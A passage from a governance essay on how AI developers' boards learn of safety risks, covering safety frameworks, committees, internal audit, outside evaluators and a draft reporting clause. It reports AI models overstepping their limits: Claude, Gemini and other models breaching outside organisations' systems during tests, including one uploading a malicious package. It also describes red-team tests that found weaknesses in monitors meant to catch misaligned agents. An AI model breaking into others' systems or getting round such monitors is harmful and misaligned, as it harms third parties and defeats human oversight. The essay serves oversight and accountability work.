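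Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Earlier versions had committed the company to pause development if its models advanced beyond its ability to keep them safe. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* recounts that version 3.0 replaced this pledge with "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", which are goals that the company publishes and grades itself against. The new version also introduced regular risk reports. Kaplan told *Time* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports more specifically that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

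Under the old policy, a finding that the safeguards were inadequate meant management had to stop, and even a director with no technical training could ask whether it had. Under the new policy, management describes the risk and argues that going ahead is reasonable, so a director has to judge that argument in order to disagree. The older duty to send the full file to the board and the Trust therefore matters more now, and it would be a real loss if the new policy had weakened it.

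Outsiders can check some of this. According to Mowshowitz, METR questioned the method behind one of Anthropic's risk reports but agreed that the risk was low.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic has a second policy for legal purposes, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Calvin called it weaker than the Responsible Scaling Policy and objected that it "contains no binding provisions whatsoever on internal deployments". If he's right, the law constrains Anthropic least on models it uses only internally. Directors are also least likely to be asked for a decision about those models.

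### Three break-ins during evaluations

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude models had breached the computer systems of three outside organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The earliest of the three incidents was in April. The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and the package ran on 15 systems.

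The announcement came 91 to 120 days after the first incident, depending on which day in April it occurred. People at Anthropic may not have known about the incident for all of that time. The announcement came nine days after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face, so OpenAI's news may have prompted Anthropic to search its own records.

It's unclear when Narasimhan and Liddell, the rest of the board or the trustees heard the news. But we can ask whether it would have reached them quickly by any of the known routes.

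- The Trust's right to advance notice wouldn't have applied, because nobody was transferring a model.
- A risk report would have covered the incidents only when the next one was due, and only if its writers knew about them.
- The channel for breaches of the policy needs an employee who sees a breach. A test environment with the wrong network settings looks like an engineering fault.
- SB 53's quarterly reports to directors also start with an employee who decides to report something.
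- Trustees who attended a board meeting would have heard whatever the board heard, and no sooner.

Each route depends on a scheduled date or on somebody recognising the problem. Anthropic's committee may have something like Boeing's one-day rule in its charter or in an internal incident plan. If it does, the remaining weak point is that staff have to recognise that an event is serious, which was also the weak point at OpenAI in June.

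Anthropic's own description of the incidents shows how that can go wrong. It told Congress in a letter that they were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Mowshowitz, citing Calvin's list of complaints, reports that the company later walked the letter back. The description suggests a problem for engineers to fix. But if a model breaks into strangers' computers when it gets the chance, a safety committee should discuss that before the next training run. If management briefed the directors in the same terms, they would have had little reason to ask for the transcripts, which could show what the models were trying to do.

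At the end of August, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The company evidently took the incidents seriously by then. As with OpenAI's pauses that month, outsiders can't easily tell whether directors asked for these measures or learned of them afterwards.

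### What the listing brings into view

The offering gave every director a personal reason to check what the company tells investors about safety. Under the securities law at issue in *Obasi*, directors can be liable for a materially false statement in the offering documents. An outside director's main defence is to have made a reasonable investigation and believed the statement, which is much more than Delaware law requires. Hastings and Razavi therefore had grounds to ask about the July incidents before the filing, even though they weren't on the safety committee. The many warnings in the prospectus weaken this incentive. For example, Anthropic told investors that it might fail to identify which capabilities need restriction, so they would find it hard to sue over such a failure.

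If a director of a listed company resigns over a disagreement about its operations, policies or practices, the company must report this within four business days and file any letter the director wrote about it. At a private company, a director can resign because management withheld test results without the public learning why. Listed companies must also describe the board's role in overseeing risk and name any director who missed more than a quarter of their board and committee meetings.

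These rules exist for investors and fit AI safety badly. Rules that the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023 require a company to explain how its directors learn about cybersecurity threats to its own systems, but not how they learn that its models have attacked someone else. A company generally has to disclose an incident only if it is important to investors, so a business worth over $1 trillion may not have to disclose a break-in that does little financial damage. Rijo notes that large parts of the commercial contracts filed with the prospectus are blacked out. The company doesn't have to file the safety committee's briefings.

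A stock market listing can even reduce the number of people who learn about a serious incident early. Directors who know about one before the public does can't trade their shares, and a leak can move the share price, so company lawyers prefer to tell only a few people. Legal experts told NPR that commercial demands may also impair decisions such as whether to delay a risky model.

Some of the most useful disclosure is voluntary, such as Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), published in October. The report is the company's first annual account of its public purpose and closes with a commentary by the Trust. However, Anthropic chooses its own measures of success, and experts quoted in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* think it has given itself wide leeway in choosing them.

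Stockholders may be able to learn more than the public about Anthropic's safety committee. Unlike OpenAI's, the committee belongs to the company itself, so a stockholder with a proper purpose can demand its minutes under section 220. Anyone with a brokerage account has been able to become a stockholder since 19 November.

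## Google and Meta: safety councils that report to management

Alphabet and Meta have been listed for more than a decade, so their boards have long had the audit committees and yearly disclosures that Anthropic is only now taking on. But frontier AI is one of several businesses at each company. Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, is part of Google, a subsidiary of Alphabet, and the outside directors sit on Alphabet's board. At both companies, staff and executives review a new model's dangers and decide whether to release it. No published rule seems to require anyone to tell the directors when a model reaches a dangerous level of capability.

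### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind has two management safety groups. The Responsibility and Safety Council "evaluates Google DeepMind's research, projects and collaborations" against the company's AI Principles, according to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*. Chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim and Helen King, the vice president for responsibility, co-chair it. Shane Legg, a co-founder and the chief AGI scientist, leads the AGI Safety Council. These three seem to be the only members Google has named publicly. All three are executives of the laboratory whose work they review, so they can easily see the evidence but have a stake in the outcome.

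The Responsibility and Safety Council's stated role is to advise and work with research and product teams. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a different group, Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum, "which approves model releases", but does not say who sits on it or whether either council can overrule it.

The report also describes an AGI Futures Council, whose members come from Google's senior management and Alphabet's board. It makes recommendations to both on the long-term risks and opportunities of AGI, including technical safety and security, while other forums handle launches. The council is the only known group in which Alphabet's directors and Google's managers discuss these risks together. Like OpenAI's first safety committee, it mixes directors with staff, so it can probably only advise the board.

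Google doesn't name the directors on this council. If they are chief executive Sundar Pichai and the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, the outside directors may learn very little from it.

### The "appropriate governance function"

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (current version April 2026) sets Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards could raise the risk of severe harm, for example by greatly helping someone carry out a cyberattack. Staff also set an earlier alert threshold to warn them that a model may reach a critical level before its next full assessment. When a model crosses this threshold, they assess how close it is to the critical level and prepare a response plan. The framework doesn't say who must approve the plan.

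If the model reaches the critical level itself, staff write a safety case. Google can then release the model only after "the appropriate governance function determines the residual risk to be acceptable". That function could be the Launch Review forum, one of the councils or some other group. In the section on governance, Google writes that responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization", but doesn't say who is responsible for what. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an article in the newsletter frontierrisk, calls the update an improvement overall but this section "thin".

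Google also reviews the framework at least once a year and sends the result to "the appropriate corporate governance bodies". These might include a committee of Alphabet's board, but the text doesn't require it. If a model at a critical level poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, Google aims to share relevant information with government authorities, but it makes no similar commitment to its own directors.

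Google's framework requires a review before the company uses a model internally for high-risk work, such as automating AI research, if the model has reached one of the framework's levels for AI research or for evading human control. For misuse, including cyberattacks, the review applies only to releases outside the company.

### Alphabet's board committees

No Alphabet committee has AI in its charter. Until October 2025 the board had an Audit and Compliance Committee. Alphabet's *2024 Proxy Statement* (2024), the document sent to shareholders before the annual meeting, said "regular reports and updates" from that committee and senior management kept the board involved in AI. The board then set up a separate Risk and Compliance Committee. Neither the new committee's charter (*Risk and Compliance Committee*) nor the *Audit Committee Charter* mentions AI.

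The new committee oversees "principal legal, policy, reputational and operational risks". According to Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026), these include risks "related to AI, as needed". But its charter excludes risks that the full board oversees directly, and Alphabet tells shareholders that the full board oversees AI. The committee's members could reasonably leave a model's test results to the board, while the other directors assume the committee is reading them.

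The committee has broad powers, including "full access to all Alphabet books, records, facilities, and employees" and the right to hire its own advisers at the company's expense. Managers with authority over risk may contact it directly at any time, whereas OpenAI has published no similar way for staff to reach its safety committee. Under Alphabet's *Corporate Governance Guidelines*, other directors "may attend any committee meeting", which gives them more access than OpenAI's directors have.

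The charter does not specify events that require a report. Management reports to the committee "as necessary or appropriate", and the committee reports to the board on the same terms or when the board asks.

The new risk committee's members are Roger Ferguson, Marty Chávez and Robin Washington, who also make up the Audit Committee. All three hold senior jobs in finance or investment. In 2025 they met 13 times as the Audit Committee and once as the risk committee, which must now meet at least four times a year. John Hennessy, the board's chair and a computer scientist, and Frances Arnold, a professor of chemical engineering and biochemistry, look better prepared to question a model test. They sit on the nominating committee but are free to attend the risk committee's meetings.

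### Meta's "senior decision-makers"

Meta replaced its safety framework on 8 April 2026 with one that *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls "significantly updated and more rigorous." The passage on responsibility hardly changed. Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, staff anticipate a model's capabilities, evaluate and mitigate its risks, and then decide. Findings at any stage "might prompt discussions" in a central review process, which ensures that "senior decision-makers" take part throughout. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* used the same phrase. Meta's overview of the process doesn't identify these people or mention directors.

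The timing of a report to directors matters especially at Meta because the framework also covers open releases, in which anyone can download the model. Directors who learn of a problem after an ordinary launch can ask management to withdraw the model, but withdrawing an open release doesn't remove the copies that people have already downloaded.

Meta (2026) told shareholders in its proxy statement that the board would stay focused on AI, including the development of frontier models. In 2025 Meta formed a risk and strategy committee and an audit and privacy committee, which oversees accounting, privacy, and product and regulatory compliance. A dangerous capability seems to belong with the risk and strategy committee, but it could go to the audit and privacy committee if management treats it as a matter of product compliance.

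The table traces the path from test results to the full board.

| Step | Google and Alphabet | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| From testers to those who decide on release | Required at a critical level; the deciding body is unnamed | Findings "might prompt" a central review |
| From those who decide to a board committee | No report required by the framework or the charters | No report mentioned in the framework's overview |
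| From the committee to the full board | "As necessary or appropriate", or when the board asks | Unclear |
| From management straight to the full board | AI strategy is a regular topic; no stated rule for test results | AI is a stated focus; no known rule for test results |

Alphabet's board may not receive even the employee reports that California's SB 53 requires developers to give their directors every quarter. Google LLC is a separate company that Alphabet owns, and if Google counts as the developer under the law, it could argue that it only has to inform its own officers and directors.

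### Shareholders ask for explicit oversight

In 2026 a Canadian investor group, acting for the pension plan of the United Church of Canada, asked Alphabet to add AI oversight to its Audit Committee's charter. The committee would have overseen the responsible development of AI and its risks to human rights. The investors said Alphabet had removed civil and human rights from its committee charters the previous October, and noted that Microsoft, Cisco and others had assigned AI to a board committee. The proposal dealt more with human rights than with catastrophic risk, but it would have required the committee to discuss matters it judged significant with the full board, which had been optional.

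Alphabet opposed it, saying that "the entire Board — not just a single committee" oversees its AI plans, that directors discuss AI strategy regularly and at length, and that broad charters let committees stay "nimble and flexible". This answers the concern that the board ignores AI, but directors can discuss AI strategy at every meeting, including chips, data centres and competitors, without hearing about a failed safeguard.

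The proposal failed at the 5 June meeting, as did the nine other shareholder proposals. Page and Brin hold 52.7 percent of Alphabet's votes with about 11 percent of its voting shares, because their Class B shares carry ten votes each. Given the turnout, they could cast about 58 percent of the votes at the meeting, enough to defeat any proposal.

The AI proposal would probably have failed even without the Class B votes. A data vendor's analysis, *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), recalculated the results without those shares and found that only two would have changed, those on executive pay and on equal voting rights. Support for equal voting rights would have risen from 31 percent to an estimated 96 percent.

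Still, the raw percentages understate support for such proposals among outside shareholders. An earlier proposal, which asked Alphabet to report on the risks of how it uses data for AI, received 12.37 percent of the vote, according to *Report on AI data usage oversight at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)* from PRI, a network of responsible investors. If Class B shares had the same weight then as in 2026 and all voted against it, about 35 percent of the remaining votes were in favour.

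The AI proposals at Meta were about personal data and would not have given directors more information about dangerous capabilities. The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative advocacy group, wanted a yearly report on the risks of the data Meta uses for AI. Meta answered that it already had extensive risk reviews and that its audit and privacy committee oversaw the subject, according to Boardroom Alpha's *Meta Platforms Inc (META) 2026 Annual Meeting*. PRI's *Board Oversight of Data Protection Assessment* records another proposal urging the board to oversee an assessment of how Meta uses chatbot conversations to personalise advertising.

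Meta shareholders rejected the outside proposals at the May meeting, as Barchart's *Meta Platforms Investors Reject Proposals as Zuckerberg Bets Big on AI* reports. Mark Zuckerberg is both Meta's chief executive and its board chair, whereas Alphabet has an independent chair. Zuckerberg also controls a majority of Meta's votes, so the directors who oversee him need his support to keep their seats.

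### The tests by Irregular

Disclosures in August and September 2026 showed that Gemini and a Meta model had also been involved in breaches during tests by Irregular, a contractor that tests AI models for security risks. It is unclear whether either company reported the breaches to its board. Both companies' proxy statements date from April, too early to mention the disclosures.

Google's framework would not have required a report to directors. Giving a model to a few trusted testers can count as a low-risk deployment, for which the "governance function" may waive the full assessment. After an incident, staff may update the safety case, and any material update goes back to the same function. The best reason to think Alphabet's directors heard is that the company lists cybersecurity among the risks its full board oversees, though managers may take that to mean attacks on Alphabet, not attacks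 by its models. Under Meta's framework, a breach is a finding that "might prompt" a discussion among executives.

Using a contractor can also add a handover. Irregular's staff may have been the first to see what the models did, in which case the developers depended on them to report it. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a fourth handover would lower the chance that a concern reaches the full board from 51 to 41 percent. A contract could offset this by requiring Irregular to notify a named director as well as its usual contact at the company.

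### Strong committees far from the laboratory

A large listed company has advantages in board oversight. Alphabet's committees keep minutes, can pay for outside experts and meet without management. Its directors also have less financial reason to rush a model, because advertising income can support the company if Gemini is three months late. The same delay could hurt a company that sells little besides AI. This advantage shrinks if directors believe a rival's chatbot threatens the advertising business.

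The bigger problem is how far the directors are from the safety work. Alphabet lists privacy, competition, child welfare and human rights among the areas of risk that AI may affect, and three part-time directors oversee much of this as well as the company's accounts. That leaves them limited time for a model's biology test, and no rule requires it to be on their agenda. Delaware's duty of oversight is strictest for dangers central to the business. Alphabet now tells shareholders that AI is "fundamental to our core operations", so it would be harder to argue now that frontier AI is a side project.

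This would be easy to fix because the committees already exist. Google could name the Risk and Compliance Committee in its framework and require a report to it within days of a model reaching a critical level or breaking into someone else's systems. Alphabet's preference for flexible charters does not prevent this, because its audit charter already has a fixed rule of this kind. An employee's anonymous complaint about questionable accounting "must be reported to the Audit Committee". The charter has no such rule for an employee who thinks a safety test was unsound.

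## Assessments that management does not write: internal audit and outside evaluators

Directors have long relied on auditors to check what executives tell them about the accounts. The auditors examine the records themselves and report to a committee of the board. Directors could get similar checks on AI safety from internal auditors, who are employees but answer to the board, and from outside evaluators, who work for another organisation.

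### The three lines model

Many large companies divide responsibility for risk among three groups, or "lines". *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes who these would be at an AI developer. The first line is the researchers and product managers, who build the models and have to manage the risks. The second is the risk, legal and compliance staff, who advise the first line and challenge its work. The third is internal audit, which checks whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports its findings to the board.

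OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) works much like a risk department. Because it answers to the chief executive, it can't replace internal audit.

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) explains that the chief risk officer reports how large the risks are, and the head of audit tells the board how far to trust that report.

This only works if executives can't punish the head of audit for an unwelcome answer. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) sets the profession's rules in its *Global Internal Audit Standards*. BDO's *Global Internal Audit Standards 2024*, the accounting firm's guide to those rules, recommends that the board approve the appointment of the head of audit, have a say in the performance review and keep a direct line to the audit team. The board's audit committee should also approve the team's budget, and executives shouldn't be able to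 dismiss the head of audit without the board's consent. A second channel to the board helps most if a reluctant executive can't block it, as in the invented example of handovers.

### What auditors would check at an AI developer

Schuett wants auditors to check whether a developer follows its own safety framework. When he wrote, the main frameworks committed companies to pause if their safeguards fell short. Pausing is expensive, so the people involved had a strong reason to conclude that the safeguards were good enough. Auditors could attend meetings, interview staff and read the documents to see whether the review of the safeguards was more than a formality. Employees could also bring them concerns they didn't dare raise with a manager.

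In the dispute over the three GPT-4 enhancements, an auditor could have checked what Altman told the board against the Deployment Safety Board's files. But Schuett thinks it is hard to tell what, if anything, internal audit would have changed in the 2023 crisis as a whole.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes audits of a model, of the systems around it (such as access controls, monitoring and incident response) and of governance (who decides, who can overrule them, and how warnings are escalated). An audit of a model gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it needs scarce specialists, can delay a release, and goes out of date quickly as people find new ways around the safeguards. A governance audit costs less and stays valid longer.

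The Hugging Face attack suggests that auditors should start with systems and governance. They could have checked whether agents in OpenAI's test environments had a route to the internet, and whether its alarm procedures got the on-call staff's findings to the leaders in charge. An auditor can check both without being able to judge a biology test.

Deciding how often to audit is more difficult. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days. At that rate, a yearly audit would cover about three releases and reach directors after most of them were out. Quarterly or continuous audits would be more current but would take up more of the safety staff's time.

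### Cost, expertise and false assurance

Internal audit slows a company down. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and Schuett thinks auditors might have added weeks or months by finding flaws in its methods. He argues that such a delay can also benefit the company, and points out that Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. The Bard example is weak evidence about safety, though, because investors were reacting to an error that was embarrassing but not dangerous.

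Few people know both auditing and AI. Schuett suggests that developers train some auditors in AI and some AI governance specialists in auditing. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a mixed team of an in-house head of audit and outside specialists. The head of audit could then see everything, while the specialists see only what their part of the work requires.

A worse danger is that directors stop asking questions because they assume the auditors have checked. In his paper on the three lines, Schuett quotes the criticism that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". Risk staff may not realise that they see only what the builders choose to show them, and auditors sometimes arrive late or side with management. He replies that these failures depend on how a company sets up the three lines and whom it hires. That may be right, but the board still has to notice when its own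 auditors have become too lenient.

There is also little evidence that the three lines reduce risk. In a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75 percent said their organisation followed the model, but Schuett found no good study of whether it works. The evidence for internal audit alone is a little better. In a survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited units, though the sample was small and the finding reflects opinion. The case for internal audit at an AI developer therefore rests mainly on incentives, because executives who want a release shouldn't be the board's only source on whether it is safe. That seems reason enough for companies of this size to pay for an audit team.

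Alphabet and other large technology companies already have internal auditors, but Schuett wrote in 2022 that these auditors often neglected the dangers AI poses to society. He proposed assigning some of them to assess these dangers instead of creating a separate team. At the end of 2025, Gomez and colleagues still found little evidence that anyone was checking how developers were governed or whether they followed their own safety frameworks.

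### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning dangers large enough to affect public health, public security or society as a whole. The European Commission (2025) published a code of practice that sets out one way to comply. In Commitment 8 of its safety and security chapter, signatories promise to allocate four responsibilities.

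| Responsibility | Who should hold it | Stated duty to report to directors |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or another suitable independent body | No rule on what the committee tells the other directors |
| Ownership: managing the risks and responding to serious incidents | Executives who run the risky business, such as the head of research | None |
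| Support and monitoring, including risk assessments | At least one executive who doesn't run research or products, such as a chief risk officer | None |
| Assurance: checking that the whole process is adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with an audit team and outside help as appropriate | Must report to the board in its supervisory role or another suitable independent body; no deadline |

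This arrangement is close to the three lines model, with the board's role added. A company that follows all of it can presume it has met this part of the code, but may allocate the responsibilities differently if that suits its structure.

The "suitable independent body" may be a council or board outside the company's management body. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) could probably qualify, although it belongs to the Foundation. Google DeepMind's safety councils would be harder to call independent, since their known members are its executives. Anthropic's 2024 policy also fits the code awkwardly, because the Responsible Scaling Officer's two roles came close to combining ownership with monitoring.

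Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code in summer 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign. The experts who led the drafting call the code "a voluntary tool" in a statement on *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the text from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute. The Act is binding, including on Meta, but companies can show compliance in ways other than following the code. According to the institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's enforcement powers, which include demanding access to a model or recalling it, were due to start on 2 August 2026.

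Signatories must describe in their safety frameworks how they allocate these responsibilities. Google does so in one vague sentence that almost repeats the code's requirement. The code lets companies publish a summary, so the EU's AI Office may have a fuller version. OpenAI addresses the legal requirements in a separate policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, as does Anthropic in its Frontier Compliance Framework.

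### A report to Brussels that directors could request

The most useful document for a director may be the Model Report that the company writes for a regulator, the AI Office. A signatory must normally submit it by the time it puts a model on the EU market, with no redactions except those national security laws require. The report contains all the relevant test results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the limitations of the safeguards. It also includes any available reports by outside evaluators, as far as existing confidentiality agreements allow.

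Management writes most of the Model Report, so it isn't an independent account. But the random samples make it harder for management to choose flattering examples, and an outside evaluator may tell the AI Office directly how much access it had. The code doesn't entitle directors to the report, but a director of a Delaware company would know it exists and could demand it as a company record. It would contain far more than the summary that directors outside the safety committee usually get.

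Commitment 9 requires a signatory to send the AI Office a first report within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. If the Hugging Face attack fell under this rule, OpenAI's report was due by 25 July. The commitment doesn't require the company to tell its board.

The AI Office may struggle to examine everything it receives. When the Commission published the code, the experts who led its drafting supported expanding the office's AI safety unit to 100 people and warned that it needed many more highly skilled technical staff.

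### Evaluators inside the company

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Korbak and colleagues, the researchers OpenAI dismissed, describe what he pledged as "ongoing, employee-like access". They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or greatly reducing outside evaluators' access. In October OpenAI was still finalising the contracts.

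A promise of access leaves open whether evaluators may write to directors without management editing what they write, what they may publish, and who can dismiss them. It isn't clear how the new contracts deal with these points, but METR's earlier work gives some idea of what companies have accepted.

In March, METR (2026) described an exercise in which one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents. The evaluator found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. None severely undermined the main claims in the company's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. The evaluator's 26-page report went to Anthropic, and some METR staff received a redacted version, so most of the evaluator's colleagues couldn't check the full findings. It is unclear whether anyone passed the report on to Anthropic's directors.

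Companies have also had some control over what becomes public. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), developers let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose before it wrote the public report. A company apparently can't rewrite METR's conclusions, but it can withhold facts that a reader would need to judge them, so a director should ask for the private report.

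METR does publish disagreements with developers. In a review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2025) agreed that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a low risk of catastrophic sabotage, but thought Opus 4 could in theory be doing a significant amount of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would not make obvious. Any director can read such a review without asking management for it. But the review may come late. According to METR's *Updates*, reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report appeared on 20 October and 5 November. METR had already published its evaluation of a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, in September.

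In all these cases, the company granted METR its access. Unless the new contracts provide otherwise, executives can presumably end that access or decline to renew it, so an evaluator who hopes to return has a reason to soften its criticism. "Employee-like" access offers little protection, since three of OpenAI's employees quickly lost their own access. Companies can also limit what evaluators examine, as OpenAI did in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

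One mildly encouraging sign is that on 22 October METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's system for monitoring misaligned behaviour. An employee of METR and an employee of Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities. METR published the results two weeks after the researchers' letter, but the work may have taken place before the dismissals.

Companies have good reason to control what evaluators take away with them. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public AI models and later probed its public systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. This risk is a reason to restrict publication and to make evaluators work on company computers, but a poor reason to stop them from writing to the company's directors, who already have a legal right to see the company's records.

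### The White House accord and the Illinois audits

Schuett notes that METR considers itself a research organisation, not an auditor. An auditor checks a company against criteria set beforehand, such as a law, a standard or the company's own policy. Two recent initiatives would give AI developers auditors in this sense.

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court. Illinois law will require audits from 2028.

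If the external auditor reports to the board committee, the accord could give directors an account other than management's, which they now lack, and companies could start at once. But a company can drop a voluntary auditor who finds too much. The Illinois law doesn't let a company stop having audits, though this helps directors only if they receive the results. Both kinds of audit depend heavily on the criteria, because an auditor who only confirms that a company followed its own policy will find little wrong if the policy is weak.

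A board committee with the power to hire advisers, such as Alphabet's Risk and Compliance Committee, can choose an auditor itself, without waiting for Illinois, and write into the contract that only the committee may end the work.

### A specimen reporting clause

The clause below is an invented example. It assumes that the company has a head of internal audit whom only the board can appoint or dismiss.

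> 1. Any employee or outside evaluator who learns of one of the following events shall tell the head of internal audit immediately:
>    (a) a model has reached the internet or another organisation's systems from an environment that should have prevented it;
>    (b) a model has obtained administrator credentials that nobody gave it;
>    (c) staff have opened a security incident because of a model's behaviour;
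>    (d) a model has reached a capability level at which the safety framework requires new safeguards.
> 2. Within 24 hours of when the employee or evaluator learned of the event, the head of internal audit shall notify every director in writing.
> 3. Within ten days of that notice, the head of internal audit shall send the safety committee a full report. Management may attach comments but may not edit or delay the report.
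> 4. Every director may read the full report, including its appendices, without giving a reason. If details could help someone cause mass harm, the company may require directors to read them on its premises without taking copies.
> 5. An outside evaluator may write to any director without management's permission. Only the safety committee may end an evaluator's access, and it shall give every director its reasons in writing.

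The events are specific so that staff don't have to decide whether something is serious before they report it. If directors received too many notices, the board could let the head of audit, whom executives can't dismiss, collect minor cases in a weekly list.

Unlike California's SB 53, the specimen makes no exception for a director accused in a report, because Delaware law limits what a board may withhold from one of its members. A board that suspects its chief executive should openly appoint a special committee instead.

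The board should adopt the clause as a resolution, because managers can rewrite a management policy. At OpenAI, the boards of both the Foundation and the company would have to adopt it, since the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) belongs to the Foundation and the engineers work for the company.
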